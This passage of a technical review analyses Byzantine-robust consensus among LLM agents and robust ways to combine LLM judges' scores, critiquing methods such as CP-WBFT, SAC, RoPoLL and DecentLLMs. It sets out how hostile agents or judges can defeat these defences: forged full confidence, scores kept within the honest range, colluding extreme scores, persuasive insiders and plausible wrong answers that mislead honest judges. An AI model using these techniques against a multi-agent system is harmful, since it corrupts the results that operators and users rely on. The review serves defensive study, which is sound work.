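A fourth agent, D, solves the problem if at most one of the four is Byzantine. B compares the value A sent it with the values C and D report receiving from A, and takes the majority. If A is honest, at most one report is false and B gets the right value. If A is Byzantine, then B, C and D are all honest, so they compare the same three values and reach the same conclusion, using a fixed default if all three differ.

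In general, n agents can be sure of agreeing despite f Byzantine ones among them only if n is at least 3f + 1. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states this theorem for networks where every agent can reach every other and messages arrive on time. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages. If some agents cannot communicate directly, the network must also stay connected after the loss of any 2f agents.

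Digital signatures remove the limit in such a network, because C cannot forge an answer signed by A. But if messages can be delayed, the limit applies even with signatures. An agent can then wait for only n − f answers, since the other f may never come. Two agents that each wait for n − f answers are guaranteed only n − 2f senders in common. If n is 3f or less, all the shared senders may be Byzantine and may tell the two agents different things. The honest agents can then split into two groups that commit to conflicting values (Xu and Ounis, 2026, *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*).

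The one-third limit is stricter than the one-half limit on votes because it allows for agents that send conflicting messages to different recipients. If a trusted program collects every answer and counts the votes, agents gain nothing by doing this, and the one-third limit does not apply. A system that tolerates more than a third of its agents being bad therefore exceeds the classical limit only if those agents could send conflicting messages.

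### Failing to agree and agreeing on the wrong answer

Classical protocols guarantee that if all honest agents start with the same value, they finish with it, even if that value is a wrong answer.

Xu and Ounis found that their protocol could certify a verdict that most honest agents had rejected. In their example, five of eight honest agents find the evidence for a claim insufficient, and three find that it supports the claim. Two Byzantine agents side with the three, which makes the vote five to five, and the protocol's published tie-break rule picks "support". Five signatures are enough for a certificate when f is 2, so the protocol issues a valid one. They fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

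In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, most failed runs timed out (*no consensus*). Agents rarely voted to stop before the honest ones had agreed on one of their starting numbers (*invalid consensus*). Without Byzantine agents, the larger model tested, Qwen3-14B, reached valid consensus in 67.4% of runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Merely warning the larger model that Byzantine agents might be present lowered its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

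Agreement often failed even in groups of eight honest agents and up to three Byzantine ones, which were within the classical limit. The stopping rule probably contributed, because a run stopped only when two thirds of all agents voted to stop. With four Byzantine agents voting to continue, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

The theorem shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but agents told only to agree may not follow one. Anand and Pappas therefore added part of a classical algorithm to a group of 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 (3B). Before an agent saw the others' proposals, a filter removed the f lowest and f highest numbers. With two Byzantine agents, the honest agents agreed in 10% of runs without the filter and 100% with it. With four, they agreed in 30% without it and 100% with it. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but agreement with the filter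 was also almost 100% in tests of 30 runs. The filter still worked when f was six and there were fewer than six Byzantine agents, or none.

These attackers were easy to filter because they proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the honest range could evade the filter. Also, any number the agents agreed on counted as a success.

Trimming works only on answers that have an order, such as numbers or judges' scores. Programs and written arguments have none, so a system has to score each one before it can trim them.

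### Confidence that outranks a majority

In CP-WBFT, a method from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, the score is the agent's confidence in its own answer. There are two ways to obtain it:

- The *prompt-level probe* asks the model to give a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The prompt describes five bands, from very uncertain to completely certain.
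- The *hidden-level probe* reads the model's internal activations. It averages them over the words of the answer at one layer, compresses the result from typically 4,096 numbers to 256, and applies a simple classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The classifier's output, also between 0 and 1, is the confidence.

Stated confidence can be unreliable even when no agent is lying. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) notes that language models can estimate their own uncertainty to some extent, but not always reliably. The hidden-level probe also makes mistakes, and its best versions correctly classified about 85% of answers on grade-school mathematics.

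In CP-WBFT, each agent first adopts the answer of a neighbour whose confidence is higher than its own. The system then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest *average* confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

The number of supporters counts for almost nothing under this rule, though Zheng and colleagues describe it as weighting. Suppose six agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.9 and one gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0. If every agent can see every other, all six switch to the wrong answer in the first step. Even without that step, the wrong answer would win by 1.0 to 0.9. Adding the confidences instead of averaging them would give the right answer a lead of 5.4 to 1.0.

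The rule did well in its original tests, which had one strong model among six weaker ones. The table shows its results on grade-school mathematics. "Agents right" is the average accuracy of the seven agents before and after the first step, and "group right" is the accuracy of the selected answer.

| Network | Stated confidence: agents right | Stated confidence: group right | Hidden-level probe: agents right | Hidden-level probe: group right |
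|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% → 90% | 90% | 14% → 100% | 100% |
| Chain | 70% → 81% | 100% | 14% → 43% | 100% |
| Star with a weak agent at the centre | 67% → 69% | 90% | 14% → 29% | 100% |

In the chain, the hidden-level probe led to the right group answer every time, although only three of the seven agents gave that answer. This would happen if only the strong agent's two neighbours copied it. A confident minority could therefore overrule the majority, which is useful when the confident agent is right.

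Zheng and colleagues describe six of the seven agents as Byzantine and report that their method exceeds the classical limit. But these six were ordinary weaker models that answered as well as they could and reported their confidence honestly, so they were faulty, not adversarial. In the complete graph with stated confidence, the six must have been right about 65% of the time for all seven agents to average 70%. Each test used only ten questions, chosen because the strong model tended to get them right and the weak one wrong. The tests therefore show that confidence can be used to pick out a strong model among weaker ones, but not that the method can withstand an attack.

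Stated confidence worked much worse on a set of safety questions, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers. In the complete graph, the group was right on 30% of them with stated confidence and 100% with the hidden-level probe. Part of the reason may be that, for these questions, the model was asked how confident it was that it *should* answer, rather than how likely its response was to be appropriate.

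### Quality and trust in a single weight

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, base an agent's weight on how good its answers are and how far it can be trusted. The weight that agent i gives to agent j is

Wᵢⱼ = αAᵢⱼ + βBᵢⱼ, with α + β = 1.

A is j's share of the total quality score and B is its share of the total trust score, so the weights add up to 1. The agent that receives the user's question becomes the leader and proposes an answer. Each of the other agents also writes an answer, and votes against the leader's answer if it considers its own better. The leader's answer passes if the votes in favour carry more than two thirds of the weight. A second round of messages then confirms the result.

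The quality scores came from 15 volunteers who rated ten models from 0 to 100. The averages ranged from 77.6 for SparkDesk to 88.7 for Qwen 2.5. Weights proportional to these averages would have been almost equal, at 9.5% and 10.9%. But Luo and colleagues first rescaled each score by its position relative to the others, which gave Qwen a quality weight of 20.6%, more than seven times SparkDesk's 2.7%.

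Trust is defined through an agent's probability of behaving maliciously. In the simulations it was drawn at random from a normal distribution, not measured, so they do not show whether a system could recognize a malicious agent.

The security proof limits the number of Byzantine agents to three out of ten, when it should limit their combined weight. If all ten models take part, the three with the highest quality scores hold 52.8% of the quality weight. With equal trust scores and α = β = 0.5, they still hold 41.4% of the total weight. If they voted for two conflicting answers and the honest agents were split, both answers could pass the two-thirds mark. To prevent this, the Byzantine agents' combined weight must stay below one third, which is harder to ensure when an attacker can choose which agents to corrupt. The leader also sets the other agents' weights, so a hostile leader could favour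 its accomplices.

Luo and colleagues measure security as the probability that the leader's answer passes. They report that their method is more secure than three other consensus methods, but this measure counts it as a success when a wrong answer passes.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

*Self-Anchored Consensus* (SAC), the method of Lee and colleagues, uses peer scores instead of the sender's confidence. The operator chooses F, the number of bad neighbours to guard against, and T, the number of rounds. Each agent first answers the question alone and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. In every round, it then does the following:

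1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores the answers it receives, using the same prompt that it used for its own.
3. It finds the answers that scored strictly below its own and discards the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reads the remaining answers, listed from highest to lowest score, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With F = 3, it discards the answers that scored 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. It keeps the answer that scored 0.7, although that answer also scored lower than its own.

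An agent never discards an answer that scores at least as high as its own, so the filter depends on how well the agent judges itself. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent with a wrong answer may discard correct ones and remain wrong. An agent that underrates its own answer has the opposite problem of discarding very little.

The scoring prompt requires the model to solve the problem step by step before judging the answer, but also to output only a number. A model that cannot reason before it responds therefore cannot write out the steps. If the software cannot read the score, it records 0.5, which avoids the false zeros that Acharya and colleagues found in panels of judges.

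### What a robust graph guarantees

Discarding messages can split a network in two. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives an example with two groups of agents, where each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. Suppose one group starts at 0, the other starts at 10, and every agent discards the highest value above its own and the lowest value below it. Each agent then ignores its only contact in the other group, so the groups never agree, even though every agent is honest and the network has many links.

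Lee and colleagues avoid this with a property called *r-robustness*. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. In the example, every agent has only one neighbour outside its own group, so the graph is at most 1-robust. A complete graph of seven agents is 4-robust.

SAC requires an (F + 1)-robust graph in which no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. A reliable agent is neither faulty nor adversarial, so F must count weak models as well as attackers. With seven fully connected agents, F can be 3. A sparser design from *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) is equally robust, but still needs 18 of the 21 possible links between seven agents.

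Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues derive two guarantees. The first is that every answer an agent retains scores at least as high as the lowest score the agent gave to any reliable agent's answer. This holds because if a Byzantine answer in the discard range survives, the agent has already discarded F others that scored no higher. At most F of its neighbours are Byzantine, and one of them gave the surviving answer, so at least one of the discarded answers came from a reliable agent.

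This guarantee concerns scores, not correctness. If an agent mistakenly gives a reliable neighbour's correct answer 0.2, it can keep any wrong answer that scores 0.2 or more without breaking the guarantee. The worst-scored reliable answer may also be wrong. In the experiments, Lee and colleagues treated the strong models as reliable, even though they got roughly one in five questions wrong on some tests.

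The proof also works only for agents that are themselves reliable. Suppose a faulty agent scores its own answer 0.1, a Byzantine answer 0.2, and every reliable answer at least 0.5. It discards nothing, so it keeps the Byzantine answer even though it scored that answer below every reliable one.

The second guarantee is that after every agent has discarded up to F neighbours, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. That agent could be Byzantine, so the guarantee does not imply Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the reliable agents also stay connected to one another. With seven fully connected agents and F = 3, a reliable agent may have three reliable neighbours and three Byzantine ones. If it scores its reliable neighbours' answers lowest, it can discard all three and hear only from the Byzantine agents.

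A (2F + 1)-robust graph would prevent this. The 2012 paper gives the same condition for the classical filter for numbers, but that filter guarantees more. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) explains that a "safe" filter makes the honest agents agree and keeps their values within the range they started with. SAC guarantees neither, and its graph condition does not stop an agent that never changes its answer from gradually winning over the others, a threat that *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studies.

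### One false claim of full confidence

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents, usually with four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary sent an answer to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents in a complete graph, before communication and after six rounds. Because the average includes the adversary, it can hardly exceed 86%.

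| Test | Strong and weak models | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| Five full commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |

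CP-WBFT failed as its formula predicts. On AIME 2025, no agent ended with a right answer, as would happen if they had all copied the adversary. On the 30 commonsense questions, the majority of honest agents was right on 5 with CP-WBFT and 25 with SAC. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, even in a small sample.

The sample is too small to show that SAC preserves accuracy exactly. The strong agents' accuracy on those questions fell from 83.3% to 66.7% in the first round and then fluctuated. It was 70.0% after the fifth round and 83.3% after the sixth, so stopping one round earlier would have made SAC look much worse. The larger tests give better evidence. On MATH-500, the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

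The attack was also much easier for SAC to resist than for CP-WBFT. Any agent that reads an answer to a different question can easily reject it, and the false confidence had no effect because SAC ignores the sender's confidence. Even so, communication sometimes lowered accuracy. In a test with four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversaries, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93% with SAC and to 10% with CP-WBFT.

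### Whether hidden-level probes can be forged

Lee and colleagues forged only stated confidence, so their results do not show that the hidden-level version of CP-WBFT would fail in the same way. That version had the best results in the original tests.

Whether an adversary could forge a score taken from a model's hidden activations depends on who runs the probe. If the operator hosts every model and reads the activations directly, an agent cannot raise its score just by claiming to be certain. But in peer-to-peer networks of independently owned agents, where this kind of protocol is most needed, each agent runs on its owner's computer and reports its own probe result, so the owner can replace that number as easily as a stated confidence.

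A probe run by the operator could still be wrong. Its classifier learned from ordinary mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it on agents that were trying to deceive. The averaging rule also makes each error more serious, since one wrong answer with a very high score is enough to win. If a probe approved 15% of wrong answers, independently of one another, it would approve at least one of six wrong agents on 62% of questions. To win, that agent would still need a higher score than the agents with the right answer. Adding up the scores would reduce this risk, but one strong agent could then no longer overrule six weak ones.

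### The cost of peer scores and their main weakness

SAC needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two in every round, one to score and one to revise. With seven agents, three rounds take 49 calls and the six rounds used in the experiments take 91, while a plain vote takes seven. The comparisons do not include a plain vote on the agents' first answers, so they do not show how much accuracy the 84 extra calls add.

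The formula assumes that an agent scores all the answers in one call, but the published prompt has room for only one answer. If each agent scored its own answer and its six neighbours' answers separately, three rounds would take 175 calls. Scoring them together takes fewer calls, but it puts the adversary's text in the same prompt as the competing answers.

Peer scoring also requires answers that differ in quality. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested SAC and CP-WBFT on a game in which agents only have to agree on a number, so no number is more correct than another. Without any attacker, SAC lowered the share of games that ended in agreement from 45.8% to 25.1%, while CP-WBFT raised it to 71.5%.

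In debates on multiple-choice questions, a single persuasive insider cut the other agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. Two defences raised it only slightly: CP-WBFT, which uses confidence based on token probabilities, to 32.3%, and SAC to 36.8%. An agent has to read an answer to score it, so a convincing false argument can raise its own score.

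## Combining the scores of a panel of judges

In peer scoring, every agent judges the others' answers. A system can instead use a separate panel of judges that write no answers, and combine their scores into one score per answer. Changing the combining rule adds little computing time, because the rule takes microseconds to compute while each judge takes seconds to run. The rule also determines how much a bad judge can distort the combined score.

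### When the mean is best

Suppose each judge's score equals the true quality plus a random error that averages zero. If the errors are independent and have typical size σ, the mean of N scores has a typical error of σ/√N, so averaging three scores reduces the error by 42%. When the errors follow a normal distribution, no unbiased rule has a smaller typical error than the mean. The median of three such scores has a typical error about 16% larger than the mean's.

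The mean does badly when a judge consistently scores too high or too low, like the judge with the false zero in the first section. With scores of 4.0, 3.8 and 0, the mean is 2.6 and the median is 3.8.

More judges do not help if they all fail in the same way. Suppose judge i gives a corrupted score on a share αᵢ of answers, those scores average μᵢ, and the true score is y. The expected error of the mean is then

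(1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y).

If every judge returns 0 on 10% of the answers that deserve a 4, the panel's mean score for those answers is 0.4 too low on average, whether the panel has three judges or thirty. Acharya and colleagues prove that a single bad judge can bias the mean by any amount, however large the panel, but their proof assumes that scores have no limit.

### Trimmed means, medians and breakdown points

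A *trimmed mean* discards the m highest and m lowest scores and averages the rest. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* uses a version that always discards at least one score from each end. With three judges, only the middle score remains, so the trimmed mean is the median. In larger panels, the designer has to choose m by guessing how many judges are bad, because too small an m leaves bad scores in the average and too large an m discards good ones.

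The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far. It is 1/N for the mean and (m + 1)/N for the trimmed mean. For the median, it is 2/3 with three judges, 3/5 with five and 5/9 with nine, and it approaches one half as panels grow. No rule can have a higher breakdown point than the median if adding a constant to every score must add the same constant to the result.

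Below the breakdown point, an attack can still change which answer wins. Suppose three honest judges give an answer 2, 3 and 4, and two colluders give it 0. The colluders lower its median from 3 to 2, so a rival answer with a median of 2.5 now wins. Two colluders in a panel of five can push the median to either end of the honest judges' range, but no further, so the median gives less protection when the honest judges disagree more.

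### Judges that score several attributes

Judges often rate an answer on several attributes, such as correctness and coherence, so each judge returns a list of numbers. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each attribute separately. The *geometric median* treats each list as a point in space and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

z = argmin Σᵢ ‖z − yᵢ‖.

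With a single attribute, this is the ordinary median. With two or more there is no closed formula, but an algorithm that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937 finds the point by repeated averaging:

1. Start from the mean of the judges' points.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate.
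4. Go back to step 2 until the estimate stops moving.

In an example from Acharya and colleagues, the true scores on two attributes are (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a corrupt judge reports (0, 5). Both numbers are within the allowed range, but the pair is 3.54 from the truth. If three honest judges report the true scores, the mean of all four reports is (1.88, 3.13), which is three times as far from the corrupt judge's report as from the honest ones. Each honest judge therefore gets three times the corrupt judge's weight, and the next estimate is (2.25, 2.75). Repeating the process gives (2.41, 2.59) and then (2.47, 2.53), and the estimates converge to the truth.

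The coordinate-wise median also returns (2.5, 2.5) in this example, although Acharya and colleagues use the example to argue that this median misses such corruption because neither number looks unusual by itself. The median can ignore a score without identifying it as unusual. The two medians can differ when the honest judges disagree. If two honest judges report (2.3, 2.3) and (2.7, 2.7) alongside the corrupt (0, 5), the coordinate-wise median is (2.3, 2.7), which on each attribute is the honest score closer to the corrupt judge's. Its distance from the truth is 0.28, compared with 0.16 for the geometric median and 1.18 for the mean. But if the honest judges report (2.3, 2.7) and (2.7, 2.3), both medians give (2.3, 2.7), so considering the attributes jointly helps only with some patterns of disagreement.

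A theorem by Stanislav Minsker limits how far corrupt judges can pull the geometric median. If a share of at least 1 − α of the judges lies within a distance r of the truth, and α is below one half, the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the truth, wherever the other judges are. This is 1.15r with one bad judge out of three, 1.34r with two out of five and 1.67r with four out of nine. Acharya and colleagues add a lower limit on the probability that enough judges are close to the truth. For three independent judges, that limit is never above 31%, and with the correlations they measured it falls to zero. They acknowledge that it is uninformative for panels this small. Minsker's result still holds, but an operator has no way to check how close the judges are to the truth without knowing the truth.

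### Four kinds of corruption

RoPoLL, a method by Acharya and colleagues, replaces the mean of a panel's scores with the geometric median. They tested it on three benchmarks with 13 open-weight judges of 4 to 675 billion parameters. HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. UltraFeedback has 1,000 answers that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes. HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two answers, which the researchers converted to a single number from −4 to 4. The released data for HelpSteer 3 cover only 100 comparisons.

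They formed four panels of three from the 13 judges. They then corrupted each judge's scores on each answer with a probability between 0% and 50%. They measured the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance from the reference scores.

| Corruption | What replaces the judge's scores | Result against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Within 0.3 points either way |
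| Inverted | The top of the scale minus the true score | Within 0.3 points either way |
| Cross-attribute | 0 or the maximum, chosen at random for each attribute | Lower error from a 10% rate upwards |
| Heavy-tailed | The true score plus 10 plus a random number of unlimited size | Error 10 to 1,000 times lower |

The main example of cross-attribute corruption uses a panel of Ministral-14B, Gemma-12B and Nemotron-12B, with 38 billion parameters in total. On HelpSteer 2 with 30% of scores corrupted, the geometric median had an RMSE of 1.18, about 19% lower than the mean's RMSE of about 1.45. The abstract on the workshop's website also claims improvements of one to three orders of magnitude for this kind of corruption, but only the heavy-tailed results are that large.

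The same panel also beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, whose RMSE was 1.55. However, the researchers also corrupted 30% of the large judge's scores, and a single judge has no other scores to offset the corrupted ones. Even the plain mean of the three small judges had a lower RMSE. The comparison shows the value of several judges that fail independently, but it provides little evidence about whether small judges are as good as large ones. An operator who expects random failures could also run the large judge three times and take the median.

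When nobody corrupted the scores, the geometric median's RMSE was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically 0.9% higher. In a control test, Acharya and colleagues replaced scores with the true score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean was then slightly more accurate, as theory predicts. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, presumably because the noisy scores were closer to the true scores than the judges' original scores were.

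All these results concern errors in scores. The tests on HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback do not show how often a panel would have chosen the wrong answer. The panel's choice depends on the gap between the candidates' scores, so an error that lowers every score equally does not change the outcome.

### Two corrupt judges out of three

A panel of three judges gives the wrong combined score if two of them are corrupt. Suppose the honest judge gives 4.0 and the corrupt judges give 0. The median is then 0, and so is the geometric median if both corrupt judges give zeros on every attribute. The mean is 1.33, which is also wrong but closer to the honest score.

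Three-judge panels often had at least two corrupted scores in the RoPoLL tests. This happens in 22% of panels when each score has a 30% chance of corruption, and in half of them when the chance is 50%. It may also explain why the mean and the geometric median gave similar results when corrupted judges returned zeros. Suppose uncorrupted judges are exactly right and corrupted ones return 0. With one corrupted judge, the geometric median equals the true score and the mean is off by a third of it. With two, the geometric median is off by the whole score and the mean by two thirds. Averaged over all panels, the geometric median has the lower RMSE only when the corruption rate is below one in six. At a 30% rate, its RMSE is 46% of the true score, compared with 40% for the mean.

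Cross-attribute corruption is easier for the geometric median to resist because two corrupted judges usually report different extremes, so their effects on the result partly cancel. Two colluding judges could prevent this by agreeing to report the same extreme values. The 19% gain therefore reflects corrupted judges that do not coordinate.

The parsing failures described in the first section are much rarer. At their average rate of 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, the same calculation gives an RMSE of 6% of the true score for the geometric median and 11% for the mean. But the software already detects which outputs it failed to parse, so leaving those scores out is an even simpler remedy.

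### How much of the largest gap clipping would remove

The two rules differed most on HelpSteer 2 under heavy-tailed corruption at a rate of 40%. For scores on a scale from 0 to 4, the mean had an RMSE of about 4,951, roughly 540 times the geometric median's 9.2.

*Clipping* replaces any score above the scale's maximum with the maximum and any score below its minimum with the minimum, which takes one line of code. After clipping, no score can be more than 4 points from the truth on any attribute, so the error of the mean cannot exceed 4 per attribute, or 8.9 if RMSE measures the distance across all five. Either way, clipping would remove more than 99.8% of the gap. It would also help the geometric median, whose error of 9.2 is larger than clipped scores could produce.

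A simplified case suggests that, with clipping, the median still reduces error when corruption is occasional, but by a factor of about two. In this case, one attribute has a true score of 3, and three judges score it exactly unless they are corrupted. Clipping turns about 77% of the corrupted judges' heavy-tailed scores into 4 and 18% into 0. At a 10% corruption rate, the median has an RMSE of 0.16 and the mean 0.29. At a 40% rate, the median has an RMSE of 0.61 and the mean 0.58.

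Acharya and colleagues define their parser as returning only scores within the scale, so this attack could not reach the panel through it, but a few out-of-range scores did get into their data. Their results are a good reason to check that scores are in range, which matters more for this attack than the choice between the mean and a median.

### How many judges a panel is worth

If judges share errors, adding more of them reduces the panel's error by less than the σ/√N rule suggests. Suppose every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of γ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance of the mean is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)γ)/N, the same as for

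N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent judges. This number is the *effective panel size*. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/5 = 1.8 judges, close to Kohli's estimate of two effective votes from nine judges. However many judges join, the effective size never exceeds 1/γ, which here is 2.

Acharya and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. At those correlations, three judges would count as 1.5 independent judges on HelpSteer and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. However, these figures compare the judges' raw scores, and the formula requires the correlation of their errors. Two judges who made no errors would give identical scores and so have a raw correlation of 1. A second measure avoids some of this problem by recording whether each judge came close to the reference scores on each answer. It gave correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, which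 may still be partly due to some answers being harder to judge than others. In a further test, accuracy improved up to three judges and then levelled off.

No rule for combining scores can remove an error that all the judges share. On UltraFeedback, 12 of the 13 open-weight judges rated honesty higher on average than GPT-4 did, although one by only 0.01 points. The three judges in the 38-billion-parameter panel overrated honesty by 0.47, 0.54 and 0.61 points, so their mean is too high by 0.54, and a median would probably do little better. An operator with labelled answers could measure each judge's usual error and subtract it, but this works only if the judge keeps scoring the same way.

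Acharya and colleagues recommend about three judges because more add little accuracy, but resistance to attack is a separate reason to have more. If each judge has a 10% chance of being hostile, independently of the others, hostile judges form a majority in 2.8% of panels of three, 0.9% of panels of five and 0.09% of panels of nine. These figures assume that the attacker has to corrupt each judge separately, so they do not apply if the judges share a compromised model or if one text deceives them all.

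Judges could also discuss an answer before scoring it. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had judges debate over several rounds until their verdicts stabilized, which was more accurate than a majority vote. But discussion makes the judges' errors dependent on each other and lets a hostile judge influence the rest. Acharya and colleagues regard the robustness of such panels as an open question.

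### Judges that gain weight by agreeing

A panel that works on many answers can also learn which judges to trust. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality*, which studies networks that pay for answers according to their scores, clips scores to a range from 0 to 10 and updates each judge's weight by

new weight = old weight × (1 + λ(0.5 − d)),

where d is the distance between the judge's score and the panel's combined score, divided by 10, and λ is a learning rate. Fixed limits keep the weight from growing or shrinking indefinitely.

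Under this rule, a judge loses weight only if its score differs from the panel's by more than five points out of ten. A saboteur that always marks a rival's answer four points below the panel's score gains weight every time. An honest judge gains weight faster, but both eventually reach the upper limit and count equally, as in Beskorovainyi's test. A lower threshold would catch the saboteur sooner, but would also penalise honest judges that disagree with a mistaken panel. The network also pays judges more for staying close to the combined score, so a judge that expects the others to be wrong still has a financial reason to agree with them.

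In the paper's simulations of four kinds of score manipulation, robust rules such as the median and trimmed mean followed a stand-in for true quality more closely than the plain mean did. Some judges' scores were negatively correlated with quality on certain tasks, so even a judge that isn't hostile can make the combined score less accurate.

### DecentLLMs

The panels so far depend on a trusted program to collect the scores. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes DecentLLMs, a system that does without one. It also has no leader, unlike the design of Luo and colleagues, which may have to start again if the leader is hostile. DecentLLMs works in three phases:

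1. Each agent answers the question by itself and sends its answer to all the judges.
2. Each judge scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, which cover factual contradictions, invented facts, departures from the instructions or the context, and faulty logic. It sends its scores to the other judges.
3. Each judge computes the geometric median of the scores for every answer and selects the answer with the highest result. The user accepts the answer that a majority of judges return.

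DecentLLMs stops hostile participants from sending conflicting messages by using *reliable broadcast*, a protocol that ensures all honest recipients accept the same version of a message. The honest judges then have identical data and do the same calculation, so they choose the same answer without voting. Ties go to the answer with the largest hash, a number computed from the answer's text and the latest block of a shared blockchain. The protocol assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that most judges are honest.

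Jo tested the system with up to nine small models as agents, from Qwen3 0.6B to Gemma3 27B, and much stronger models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs got 71 right, while two leader-based methods got 64 and 50.

Jo estimated those two figures without running the rival methods, assuming that a leader whose answer ranked about a third of the way down the list would win a two-thirds vote and that one whose answer ranked in the middle would win a majority vote. With nine agents, this amounts to comparing the judges' first choice with their fourth and fifth choices. The result shows that the judges' rankings contain useful information, but not that DecentLLMs beats a plain vote on the agents' answers or one of the judges answering the question directly.

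DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many participants were hostile. The leader-based methods slowed down with each additional hostile agent, but Jo simulated them in the worst case, where every hostile agent becomes leader before any honest one does.

### One plausible wrong answer

Jo tested the system on a question with ten answers, adding hostile judges to a panel of eight honest ones. The hostile judges gave full marks to one hostile agent's wrong answer and zero to every other answer. The system chose a right answer with up to six hostile judges. With seven, it chose the hostile agent's answer, although eight of the 15 judges were honest. Seven is above the protocol's stated limit of six but below the geometric median's breakdown point of eight out of 15.

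The breakdown point doesn't prevent this failure because it only rules out unlimited errors, and a small error can change the ranking. The seven hostile judges all report the same point, so they pull the geometric median in one direction, while the honest judges' scores are scattered and their pulls partly cancel.

Simpler rules do about as well on the same data. Jo's table lists the total score out of 100 that each judge gave each answer. If every additional hostile judge behaves like the one in the table, the mean of these totals picks a right answer with up to five hostile judges, one fewer than the geometric median. The ordinary median of the totals picks a right answer with up to seven. In this example, therefore, most of the protection comes from limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100, and treating the criteria jointly is a disadvantage.

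The hostile answer was also easy to reject. Jo made hostile agents insert advertisements and change numbers, and no honest judge gave this answer more than 39 out of 100. An honest agent's wrong answer to the same question was much more convincing, finishing fourth with 83.0 points against the winner's 88.2. If one hostile judge had given that wrong answer 100 and every other answer zero, it would have won under both the mean and the median of the totals, despite eight honest judges. The number of hostile judges a panel can tolerate therefore depends on how far the honest judges score the best right answer above the best wrong one, and an attacker can make that margin small by writing a plausible answer.

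Lee and colleagues similarly object that DecentLLMs is brittle when judges' scores vary widely. Jo acknowledges the problem and suggests letting the judges debate to reduce the variation. Lee and colleagues mistakenly describe DecentLLMs' rule for combining scores as a geometric mean, which would be far weaker because a single zero score would make the result zero. They also object that DecentLLMs requires every agent to be able to reach every judge, whereas their own method, SAC, works on sparser networks.

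Chu objects more broadly that fault-tolerance guarantees assume a fixed and known number of hostile participants. In a deployed system, an attack can spread from one agent to another, or a compromised supplier can affect many at once. This objection applies to any panel that relies on a median. In Jo's example, going from six hostile judges to seven changed the result from a right answer to the attacker's, and an operator cannot tell from the scores how close the panel is to that point. Chu also credits Jo with a proof that language-model agents need new methods of verification, but Jo's paper contains no such proof.

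## Answers written to trick the judge

A panel's breakdown point measures how many corrupt judges it can withstand, so it describes protection against an attacker who has to take over judges one at a time. But an attacker can instead write an answer that misleads honest judges, and one answer may mislead several. Researchers have tricked most kinds of judge this way since 2024. The strongest judges of late 2026 resist simple versions of the attack, but many small, cheap ones do not.

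### Instructions and answers in one input

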